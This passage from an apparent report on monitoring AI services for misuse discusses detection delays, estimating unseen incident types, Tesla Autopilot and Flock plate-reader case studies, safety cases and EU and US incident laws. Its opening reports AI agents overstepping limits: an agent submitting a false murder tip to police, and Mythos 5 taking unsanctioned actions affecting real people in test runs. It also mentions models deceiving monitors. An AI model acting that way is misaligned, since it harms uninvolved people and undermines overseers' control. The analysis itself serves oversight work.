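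In other cases, outsiders reported the problem. According to Park, the operator of a link-shortening service reported Claude's use of it, although Anthropic had already noticed the practice. The UK AI Security Institute reported separate failures from its own tests. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a security exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off, so this 21% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

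In response to the cases in its October report, Anthropic notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring, although some tests of web search are hard to run realistically without the web. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the test instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But users give agents vague instructions every day, and better-written tests would not protect those users.

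### Time to detect and time to respond

The 81 days include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Fortune gives only the dates of the submission and the notification, so we can't tell which delay was longer. Knowing which was longer matters because a company shortens the first delay with better monitors and searches, and the second with clear responsibilities and a list of people to call.

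Suppose that people use a new bypass successfully λ times a day. If the provider needs *T*₁ days to detect it and a further *T*₂ days to contain it, the number of successful uses is

λ(*T*₁ + *T*₂).

If people on the imagined service use the bypass five times a day, and the provider takes 60 days to detect it and two more to contain it, there are 310 successful uses. Halving the detection time would prevent 150 of them, while halving the containment time would prevent five. This calculation assumes a steady rate. If the bypass spreads from person to person, most of the uses come in the last few days, and a fast response would prevent more uses than calculated here.

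Telling the people affected by a failure is a separate task from stopping it, and some laws set deadlines for this notification. Even if a provider stops a failure within an hour, a victim may not learn of it for months.

### Grok's image editing

Misuse of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was detected almost immediately, but the response was slow. In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users edit posted images with Grok. People used it to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

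The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. The sexualised category included people in underwear or swimwear, and the count does not show how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent, though even a tenth would be about 300,000.

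On 9 January 2026, X made its first fix, limiting image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the pictures there, but subscribers still could, and people could still use Grok's separate app. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot and still obtained sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests. X could have withdrawn the button as soon as the pictures appeared and restored it once a repair had passed such a test.

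The harm was also easy to foresee. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had existed since 2019, xAI's own rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people, and consumer groups had complained about the company's earlier image tool in August 2025. A tester who uploaded a stranger's photograph and asked to see the person in a bikini would presumably have found the failure within minutes.

Providers can sometimes anticipate failures that surprise the public, depending on how precisely the failure is described. Hardly anyone would have predicted that an AI agent would send a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. But an engineer who knew that the agent would carry out invented tasks on random live web pages could have predicted that it would sooner or later submit a form it shouldn't. Blocking all form submissions would have prevented the tip even if nobody had foreseen it. New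 bypasses are harder to anticipate, because a provider can be confident that someone will find one without knowing what it will be.

Providers need detection partly because some failures are new and partly because providers fail to guard against some known dangers. For known dangers, detection is a poor substitute for testing before release, and it prevents nothing if the provider is slow to act on what is detected.

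### Estimating what is still unseen

A provider that sorts its incidents by type can estimate how often to expect a new one. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a log contains *N* incidents, and *N*₁ of them are the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about

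*P*(new) ≈ *N*₁/*N*.

If 40 of 500 logged incidents are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly 40/500, or 8%. About four of the next 50 incidents should then be of types not yet in the log.

To see why this works, remove one incident at random and check whether the other 499 include its type. They lack it only if the removed incident was one of the 40, which has a probability of 8%. The next incident will be compared with 500 earlier ones instead of 499, which makes almost no difference. More formally, if type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the average value of *N*₁/*N* over many such logs is

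Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹,

and this is exactly the chance that an incident belongs to a type absent from *N* − 1 others.

The estimate measures how often new types of misuse appear, not how much harm they do. It also depends on how analysts sort the incidents. If they file everything under "fraud" or "hacking", *N*₁ and the estimate are both zero. Analysts can make the same mistake less obviously by matching every case to an existing catalogue. MITRE's, for example, had no entry for the espionage group's orchestration of Claude. The formula also uses only logged incidents, so it leaves out any kind of misuse that no monitor, user or tester ever notices.

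The formula also assumes that incidents are independent and that the mix of types stays the same, but attackers who adapt can violate both assumptions. When a provider blocks one bypass, the people who relied on it look for another, so new types may become more common just after a repair. Attackers copy each other, so a known bypass can spread online. If that produces 500 more incidents, the estimate falls from 8% to 4%, although new types may be turning up as often as before.

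Counting each coordinated campaign as a single incident reduces the effect of copying. To check whether the mix of incidents is changing, the provider can compare an old estimate with what happened next. Suppose the provider estimates from the log at the end of June that 8% of July's incidents will be of new types, but 30 of the 150 (20%) are. That is far more than chance would explain, so the provider should rely on recent months and expect estimates from the older log to be too low.

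## Two worked cases: driver assistance and licence-plate readers

Much of the evidence about misuse of chatbots comes from the companies that run them, but outsiders could examine records of two other systems. One is Autopilot, which steered Tesla cars for about ten years while a US regulator collected reports of crashes. The other is a camera network, built by the company Flock Safety, that police across the United States use to find cars by their licence plates. Both systems had a stated purpose and a check on their users, and people misused both while passing the check.

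### What Autopilot required of drivers

Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. The driver has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and it intended Autosteer for highways without crossings or traffic lights. The car did not enforce this limit on where Autosteer could be used, so people could switch Autopilot on elsewhere.

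A car cannot observe attention directly, so Tesla used a sensor to detect whether the driver was applying a turning force to the steering wheel. If the sensor in a 2020 Model 3 detected too little force, the car displayed a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written message to turn the wheel slightly, according to *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024). After about 15 seconds at most, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and Autosteer could not be switched on again for the rest of the trip. From 2021, Autopilot also used a camera facing the driver, according to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

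The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first investigated Autopilot after a Tesla hit a lorry crossing a highway in May 2016. It found no trend that pointed to a safety defect, noted that Tesla had since added the lockout, and closed the case. It said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

### What 956 crashes showed

A later NHTSA investigation began with Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Investigators had video, data logs and other detailed evidence for the earlier 446 crashes. For the later 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, though they had video and logs for some.

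| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, too little evidence, or Autopilot unrelated or not fully on | 377 | 15 |

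The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of those, it was visible for at least five seconds. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 156 metres in that time, normally enough to stop on a dry road. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

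These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention check. The regulator concluded that the warnings had not kept them engaged, and that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a weak check with few limits on how drivers could use the system. In the other companies' cars it tested, lane-keeping resumed by itself after a driver adjusted the steering. In a Tesla, the same adjustment met resistance and switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer. The regulator also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

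The closing statement, NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. According to the statement, this gap led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", and such misuse apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The regulator thus treated drivers' misuse as evidence of a product defect. Tesla could not defend itself simply by pointing to its instructions, because it could have expected people to ignore them.

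The review does not show whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. It covers only crashes, not the occasions when the system or an attentive driver avoided one, and it has no reliable count of crashes per mile. Tesla could not supply one because its cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device fired, and airbags inflate in 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not learned of from its cars' automatic reports. The finding about attention is much stronger because it rests on what drivers did in the seconds before each impact.

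### How drivers learn the timing of a reminder

Two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology help explain how people could pass the check without paying attention. In one, Mueller and colleagues lent a 2020 Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. The volunteers had 90 minutes of training, then drove the car as their own for a month. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road. The cars used only the steering-wheel sensor to check attention.

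Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders. All but 72 ended at the first stage, usually within about three seconds. The researchers estimated how the rates changed, allowing for differences between drivers.

| Per 1,000 miles with Autopilot on | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage | 262 | 331 | up 26% |
| Reminders that escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | down 64% |

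The video showed that drivers had become less attentive, although the second row alone could suggest the reverse. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities. They had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated, and they responded just before that point.

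A short calculation shows what such learning does to a monitor. Suppose that 1% of attentive drivers and 10% of distracted ones at first fail to answer a reminder in time. A failure then multiplies the odds that a driver is distracted by

0.10/0.01 = 10.

If practice brings the distracted drivers' failure rate down to 1%, the ratio is 1, and a missed reminder no longer distinguishes them from attentive drivers. The sensor works as well as before, but it now measures how well drivers know the routine.

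The check also produced many false alarms. In about half of the reminders where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers who often get reminders while holding the wheel have some reason to treat them as a chore.

The lockout seems to have worked better, though the evidence is thin. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but 12 of the 16 happened to one person. The study shows that people can learn a safeguard's timing on their own within weeks, but with 14 volunteers, 12 of them men, it cannot show how common any of this behaviour is among Tesla owners.

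The other study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), covered 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system also steers within a lane and requires hands on the wheel. All the drivers were more likely to eat, groom themselves or handle a phone with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. Volvo's dealers updated the cars twice during the study, so the drivers fell into three groups. The last group's cars gave warnings that escalated in colour and sound, but these drivers were still distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

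The new warnings did not necessarily make matters worse. The last group also had a different introduction to the car, which stressed the benefits of automation, and the researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on highways. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences. Still, the result does not support the idea that louder reminders are enough.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor, because looking at the road is closer to paying attention than holding the wheel is. But where a driver looks is still only a proxy for attention. The researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers can have their eyes on the road and still "be a million miles away".

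### The recall and the doubts about it

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot, about two million, stating that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that did not require a garage visit. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts. Tesla made the attention check stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway, and just after a driver switches Autopilot on. It also enlarged the warnings on some models, introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, and offered a setting that makes it clearer when Autosteer has switched off.

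Within five months the regulator had opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident. When the regulator tested the system without a view from the cabin camera, warnings began no earlier than before the update. The clearer setting for Autosteer was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of one of the new checks after releasing it.

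Twenty crashes may sound like proof of failure, but the number means little alone. The regulator's review had found 216 crashes of the same three types in roughly a year before September 2023, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes came in about four and a half months, which is between four and five a month. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the update prevented three-quarters of the crashes. The later count was preliminary, some reports arrive late, and cars received the update at different times. The useful comparison is

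(*k*₁/*m*₁)/(*k*₀/*m*₀),

where *k*₀ and *k*₁ are the crashes before and after the update, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the miles that people drove with Autopilot on. A value well below 1 would suggest that the remedy helped. The regulator asked Tesla for these mileages week by week, for cars with and without the update.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a visit to a garage could reach so many cars. However, the figure counts installations and does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. NHTSA began its inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, according to its *RQ24009 Open Resume* (2024), and the inquiry appears to be still open.

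Meanwhile, Tesla has changed the product. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. Tesla stopped using the name there, and in January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot throughout the United States, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). It also added wording to the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise the system.

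NHTSA has turned its attention to that system. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA expanded one investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and raised it to the stage that usually precedes a recall. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks whether Full Self-Driving warns drivers in time when poor visibility impairs it. NHTSA has also objected to Tesla's publicity. Its list of statements that might encourage people to rely on the system too much includes one from August 2025, which weakened Tesla's own instructions by saying that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

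In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on new federal filings. The filings show that one of the two systems was on, but not that it caused the crash, and redactions limit what the public can learn from them. In China, Tesla is recalling 2.74 million cars to add in-cabin driver monitoring, according to *Tesla recalls 2.74 million China-built Model 3 and Y EVs* (Hilotin). The recall corrects the driver check itself, years after crashes in the United States exposed its weakness.

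### A typed reason for each licence-plate search

Flock's cameras photograph passing cars, and its software reads the licence plates. An officer who enters a plate can see where and when the cameras recorded it. Police forces can share these records, so a single search may cover thousands of towns. The system is meant for solving crimes and finding missing people, and some states restrict its use further by law. Illinois, for example, forbids its police from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement or for other states' efforts to pursue people over abortions.

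The officer has to type a reason before searching. The system logs it with the officer's name or account, the time and the number of camera networks searched. An auditor can read the log later, but the software cannot check whether the reason is true, and it accepts a single word such as "investigation".

Journalists and campaigners obtained these logs through public-records laws and found much of the misuse that became public in 2025. In May the news site 404 Media reported that a log from Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches by police around the country that seemed to be for immigration enforcement or on behalf of federal agencies. These searches were easy to find because the officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" or "ICE", the initials of the federal immigration agency.

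The same site then reported that a sheriff's office in Texas had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and had typed in, as the reason, that she had had an abortion. The sheriff replied that her family feared for her safety, and Flock also described the case as a search for a missing person. In October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, published police documents showing that deputies had opened a death investigation over the abortion and discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge her. The typed reason was more informative than the official explanation, and without it people outside the sheriff's office would have had little cause to ask for the documents.

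Government audits also found that outside agencies had access they should not have had. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to cameras in the state, contrary to state law. Flock's chief executive acknowledged that the company had communicated poorly and had not set up separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies. In early 2026 the police chief of Mountain View, California, switched off the city's cameras after an audit showed that outside agencies, some of them federal, had searched the city's data without the department's permission. Both problems came from incorrect sharing settings rather than from officers lying about their reasons for a search, so finding them required someone to compare the settings with the rules.

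During 2025, Flock also removed several states, including Illinois, from its national search, introduced filters for words that suggest a forbidden purpose, and began to replace free text with a menu of offences. Restricting sharing is the most dependable of these measures because it works whatever the officer types. The filters will stop officers who do not know the law, but others can get around them by choosing another word.

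A filter of this kind can also make later audits less reliable. As a hypothetical example, officers make 1,000 forbidden searches and type the true reason for 300 of them. An auditor who searches the log for telltale words finds at most 300. If the software then rejects those words, officers might retry 200 of those 300 searches with a vague reason and give up on the rest. That would leave 900 forbidden searches, a tenth fewer than before, but the auditor would find none of them.

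Reading every logged search is impractical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation collected about 12 million searches from more than 3,900 agencies and found hundreds connected with protests. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than 33,000 hours to read them all. An auditor could instead check a random sample against police case files to test whether the stated reasons were true. Software could also look for patterns that do not depend on the stated reasons. In a Kansas case that became public in 2024, a police chief had looked up the cars of his former girlfriend and her new partner more than 200 times, a pattern that few genuine investigations by a small police force would produce.

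### Watching behaviour and recording a reason

Autopilot's sensor responded to what drivers did, while Flock's log recorded what officers said they were doing. Behaviour is usually better evidence because it is harder to fake than a written statement. But with practice, drivers could turn the wheel slightly every so often almost as easily as officers could type "investigation". A signal's value depends on how much harder it is for a misuser to produce than for a legitimate user, and on whether that difference lasts once people know what the monitor looks for.

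General AI services receive both declared reasons and evidence from behaviour. A user's claim to be an authorised security tester is a declared reason, and a provider that accepts it without checking has little more evidence than Flock's log provides. The user's requests are behaviour, and they are much more informative than the force on a steering wheel. For customers with vetted access, a provider can compare the requests with the declared reason. If someone who applied to protect a hospital's network spends a week probing a bank's, the mismatch is more informative than the application or any single request.

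The Autopilot studies also suggest caution when a monitor's alarms decline. Drivers received fewer escalated warnings in the fourth week because they timed their responses better, which the researchers knew only because they had separate cameras. An AI provider whose flags fall by half after a new warning could wrongly conclude that misuse has fallen. It needs evidence unaffected by the warning, such as a random sample of unflagged conversations or reports from victims.

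Other parts of the two cases apply less well to chatbots. Crashes are public events that leave wreckage, police reports and recorder data, so a regulator could find some that the manufacturer had missed. A successful fraud written with a chatbot may leave no evidence that a chatbot was used. Journalists can sometimes obtain the logs of police licence-plate searches by law, but they have no access to a private company's conversation records, for good privacy reasons. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to correct an AI provider than to correct Tesla or Flock.

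The users of these systems also differ from those who misuse AI services. Most distracted drivers do not want to crash, so a loud tone or a week's suspension serves their own interests, whereas a fraudster intends the harm and will look for another account. Police officers work for employers who can identify and dismiss them, but many chatbot users are known only by an email address. Suspending users and requiring them to log their reasons probably deters careless users of AI services reasonably well, but determined ones much less.

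Misuse is also much more common behind the wheel than on the imagined assistant. If a driver is distracted 30% of the time, a check with a 10% false-positive rate and a recall of 80% has a precision of

0.3 × 0.8/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%.

At the assistant's base rate of one serious case in 100,000 conversations, the same check would have a precision of less than 0.01%. Tesla could act on a crude sensor because most alarms would be right and a false one only required the driver to turn the wheel slightly. An AI provider cannot do the same for rare, serious misuse, but it could for common, careless misuse, such as relying on an answer about medicine without checking it.

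## Judging whether the monitoring is good enough

The researchers who studied Autopilot could check its warnings against video from inside the cars. Someone judging an AI provider's monitoring, such as a regulator or a hospital choosing a supplier, rarely has comparable evidence. The provider can describe its classifiers and count its bans, but nobody can tell from either how much misuse it missed.

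### Monitoring practice as NIST found it

There is also no agreed standard to hold a provider to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reviewed current practice for NIST, the US standards agency. The review drew on 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorted monitoring into six kinds.

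| Kind of monitoring | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does its job |
| Operational | Whether the service stays up and runs consistently |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives |

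Misuse by users falls partly under security and partly under compliance, where Rao and colleagues put breaches of a provider's terms of service. They list "minimal tracking" of such breaches as a gap. More generally, participants complained that they had no trusted guidelines for methods or tools, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The only barrier listed specifically under security is that a model might deceive its monitors, and users who deceive the provider get much less attention.

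The evidence for the gap in tracking is thin. Workshop participants said that many organisations do not check whether other developers have adapted their models for uses such as producing child sexual abuse material. The report also cites a paper by Klyman, who co-wrote the report, that found little public information about how developers respond to breaches of their policies. But a company may track breaches carefully without publishing anything about them.

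A study like this can show what kinds of difficulty practitioners run into, and it is good evidence that they lack a common standard, but it can't show how many providers monitor badly. The organisers chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, and they worked from notes, not recordings. The literature review stopped at June 2025, before the companies introduced many of the arrangements described in earlier sections. A buyer can reasonably conclude from the study that a provider's claim to follow "industry standards" for monitoring means little, but can't use the study to grade a particular provider.

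### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

Without a standard, a provider can still write a *safety case* and let others examine it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse. The developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to help with the harm, or accept that it is and argue that the safeguards will prevent misuse.

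In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out the second kind for an imaginary developer that wants to show its assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The case concerns *novices*, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause a large-scale harm.

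The developer pays red-teamers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how many answers each obtains for the hours spent. Banning the red-teamers would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Monitoring affects the result through the number of bans, since a monitor that misses suspicious requests causes fewer bans and so delays an attacker less.

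The developer then converts the lost time into risk. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards, and that evading the safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days of work, the model assumes that

*p*_with(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_without(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker makes the same progress as before but more slowly. The expected harm per year is

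*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would be expected if the assistant did not exist.

In an invented example, an attacker's plan needs 60 requests, which take 30 days at two a day. Safeguards add 90 days, including 20 spent replacing banned accounts. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty would persist for 120, the safeguards cut the number who finish by 90%. If the monitor stopped triggering bans, the plan would take 100 days, and somewhat more attackers would finish it.

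The estimate has to change after release, because many more people look for bypasses and share them. Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue working, with access to any bypasses circulating online or for sale. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they show how to test it. In a simulation with example values, a universal bypass suddenly made the safeguards useless, and the risk took three months to pass the limit. A month was therefore short enough for that slow-moving harm, but it would be far too long for one that takes a few days.

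Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. They assume that a newly released bypass does not change how often people attempt the harm, although an easy method might well attract more of them. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only by saving time, which leaves out people who could never have succeeded without it. The team testing bans can't legally use stolen accounts, so experts have to estimate how much those would help. This estimate matters because criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks in a case Anthropic described.

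The most serious weakness is the claim that the assistant could cause this class of harm in only one way. The evidence for this is expert assessment, so the argument depends on experts having thought of every route, and monitoring was needed in the first place because that is difficult. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is harder to apply when there are many routes to harm, or when a few answers are enough to cause it. The method suits a long weapons project much better than fraud, which takes many forms.

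Even so, a safety case helps someone judge a provider because it separates claims the provider has tested from claims that rest on opinion. A buyer who disagrees with the final risk figure can still learn, for example, that nobody has measured how long a banned user takes to return.

### Measuring what the monitor misses

A provider can test its monitoring on the live service by planting cases. Staff who did not build the monitor open ordinary accounts and act out misuse against fake targets, without telling the reviewers. Suppose they plant 50 cases. The monitor flags 45, reviewers correctly recognise 36 of those as misuse, and someone acts in time on 30. The monitor's recall is 90%, but the provider stopped only 60% of the cases. With so few cases, the true rate at which the provider stops misuse like this could plausibly be from 45% to 74%.

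Unlike a benchmark of monitors, planted cases of misuse test the whole process from flag to response. But they resemble only the misuse that the people who write them thought of, so a provider should regularly change who writes them and base some cases on recent incidents elsewhere.

Time to detection is harder to measure than it looks, because a provider can time only the cases it finds. Suppose 100 frauds begin on the same day, and the provider finds 50 of them after two days and never finds the others. Its average detection time is two days. If better monitoring then uncovers ten of the missing frauds after 200 days, the average rises to

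(50 × 2 + 10 × 200)/60 = 35 days.

A provider's average time to detect misuse can look far worse after its monitoring improves, because the average leaves out undetected cases and rises when staff start catching long-running ones they used to miss. It is better to report what share of planted test cases staff detected within a day, a week and a month. The provider knows when each planted case began and can count those nobody found.

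Reviewers could look for real misuse that the monitor missed by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. This works for common misuse but not for rare misuse. If the imagined assistant's monitor catches 90 of the 100 serious cases a day, the other ten are spread among nearly 10 million unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read about a million of them to find one case. At two minutes each, that would take more than 33,000 hours.

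Comparing two channels takes much less work. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose automatic monitors find 60 cases of fraud in a month, reports from victims and other companies reveal 40, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The reports included 20 of the monitors' 60 cases, or a third. If they are equally likely to include any other case, the 40 reported cases are a third of the total, so

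*N* ≈ (60 × 40)/20 = 120.

The provider knows of 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different cases, so it has missed about 40. With numbers this small, chance alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 150.

The estimate is too low if both channels tend to find the same obvious cases. Suppose another 100 frauds are so well hidden that neither the monitors nor the victims notice them. The three counts and the estimate of 120 stay the same, but the true total is 220. Participants in NIST's workshops raised a related problem, the *streetlight effect*, in which people search where data is easy to get.

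The estimate can also be too high. If one channel covers mainly the consumer app and the other mainly business customers, few cases will appear on both lists, however thorough each channel is. Failing to match cases across the lists has the same effect. If staff recognise only 10 of the 20 shared cases, perhaps because the fraudsters used different accounts, the estimate doubles to 240.

A provider could also make the result look better by passing tips between the channels. If all 40 cases on the second list came from the first, the estimated total would be 60 and the provider would appear to have missed nothing. The channels therefore have to record their cases separately before sharing them. A third channel helps show whether the first two are independent, though it can't reveal cases that none of the three can detect.

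### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to monitor AI systems or report serious incidents, but they cover misuse by users unevenly.

| Duty | Applies from | Does it cover misuse by users? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Foreseeable misuse, according to draft guidance |
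| EU: incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes, if it leads to serious harm |
| EU: safeguards against sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes, explicitly |
| California: SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Only at catastrophic scale |
| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Mainly at catastrophic scale |

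Under the EU's AI Act, the broadest monitoring duty applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. Article 72 requires their providers to collect and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime, as Standard Intelligence's *Post-market monitoring* explains. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, and Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of rights, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents.

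These periods begin when the provider becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never looks for misuse will become aware of less of it, so the reporting duty alone gives providers little reason to look. The monitoring duty is meant to give them one.

It is unclear when these duties take practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they formally apply already. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, and until they apply, it is unclear which providers the duties bind. The new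 regulation also exempts most systems put on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design changes significantly. A hospital that buys an older system may therefore have to write monitoring duties into its contract.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes both an "incident" and a "malfunctioning" of the system. Under the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance, a malfunction includes a failure to perform as the provider stated, either in the intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* also reports that the draft considers harm from both kinds of use. The reporting duty would therefore cover some misuse, but the draft leaves it unclear whether a provider must report harm from misuse that could not reasonably have been foreseen.

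The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds detail, including monitoring after release and reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. Companies can rely on the code to show that they comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they do. The duty to report extends beyond malfunctions, so it should cover someone using a model in a deadly attack, but it does not require a report for every attempted fraud.

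The 2026 regulation contains the newest and clearest legal requirement to deal with misuse. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits systems that can readily produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must prevent such images and "correct observed or reported misuse", and the regulation lists abuse detection as one possible measure. But the ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, so many of the pictures Grok made of adults in underwear or swimwear would probably fall outside it.

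California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents are failures by the developer that result in death or injury, such as losing control of a model or letting someone steal it. Misuse counts when it causes a catastrophe, for example if a model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version largely follows California's, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

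A provider could therefore comply with both state laws and still miss nearly all the fraud on its service. Compliance is good evidence that a company has a way to report disasters, but weak evidence that it can find ordinary misuse.

### Who can check from outside

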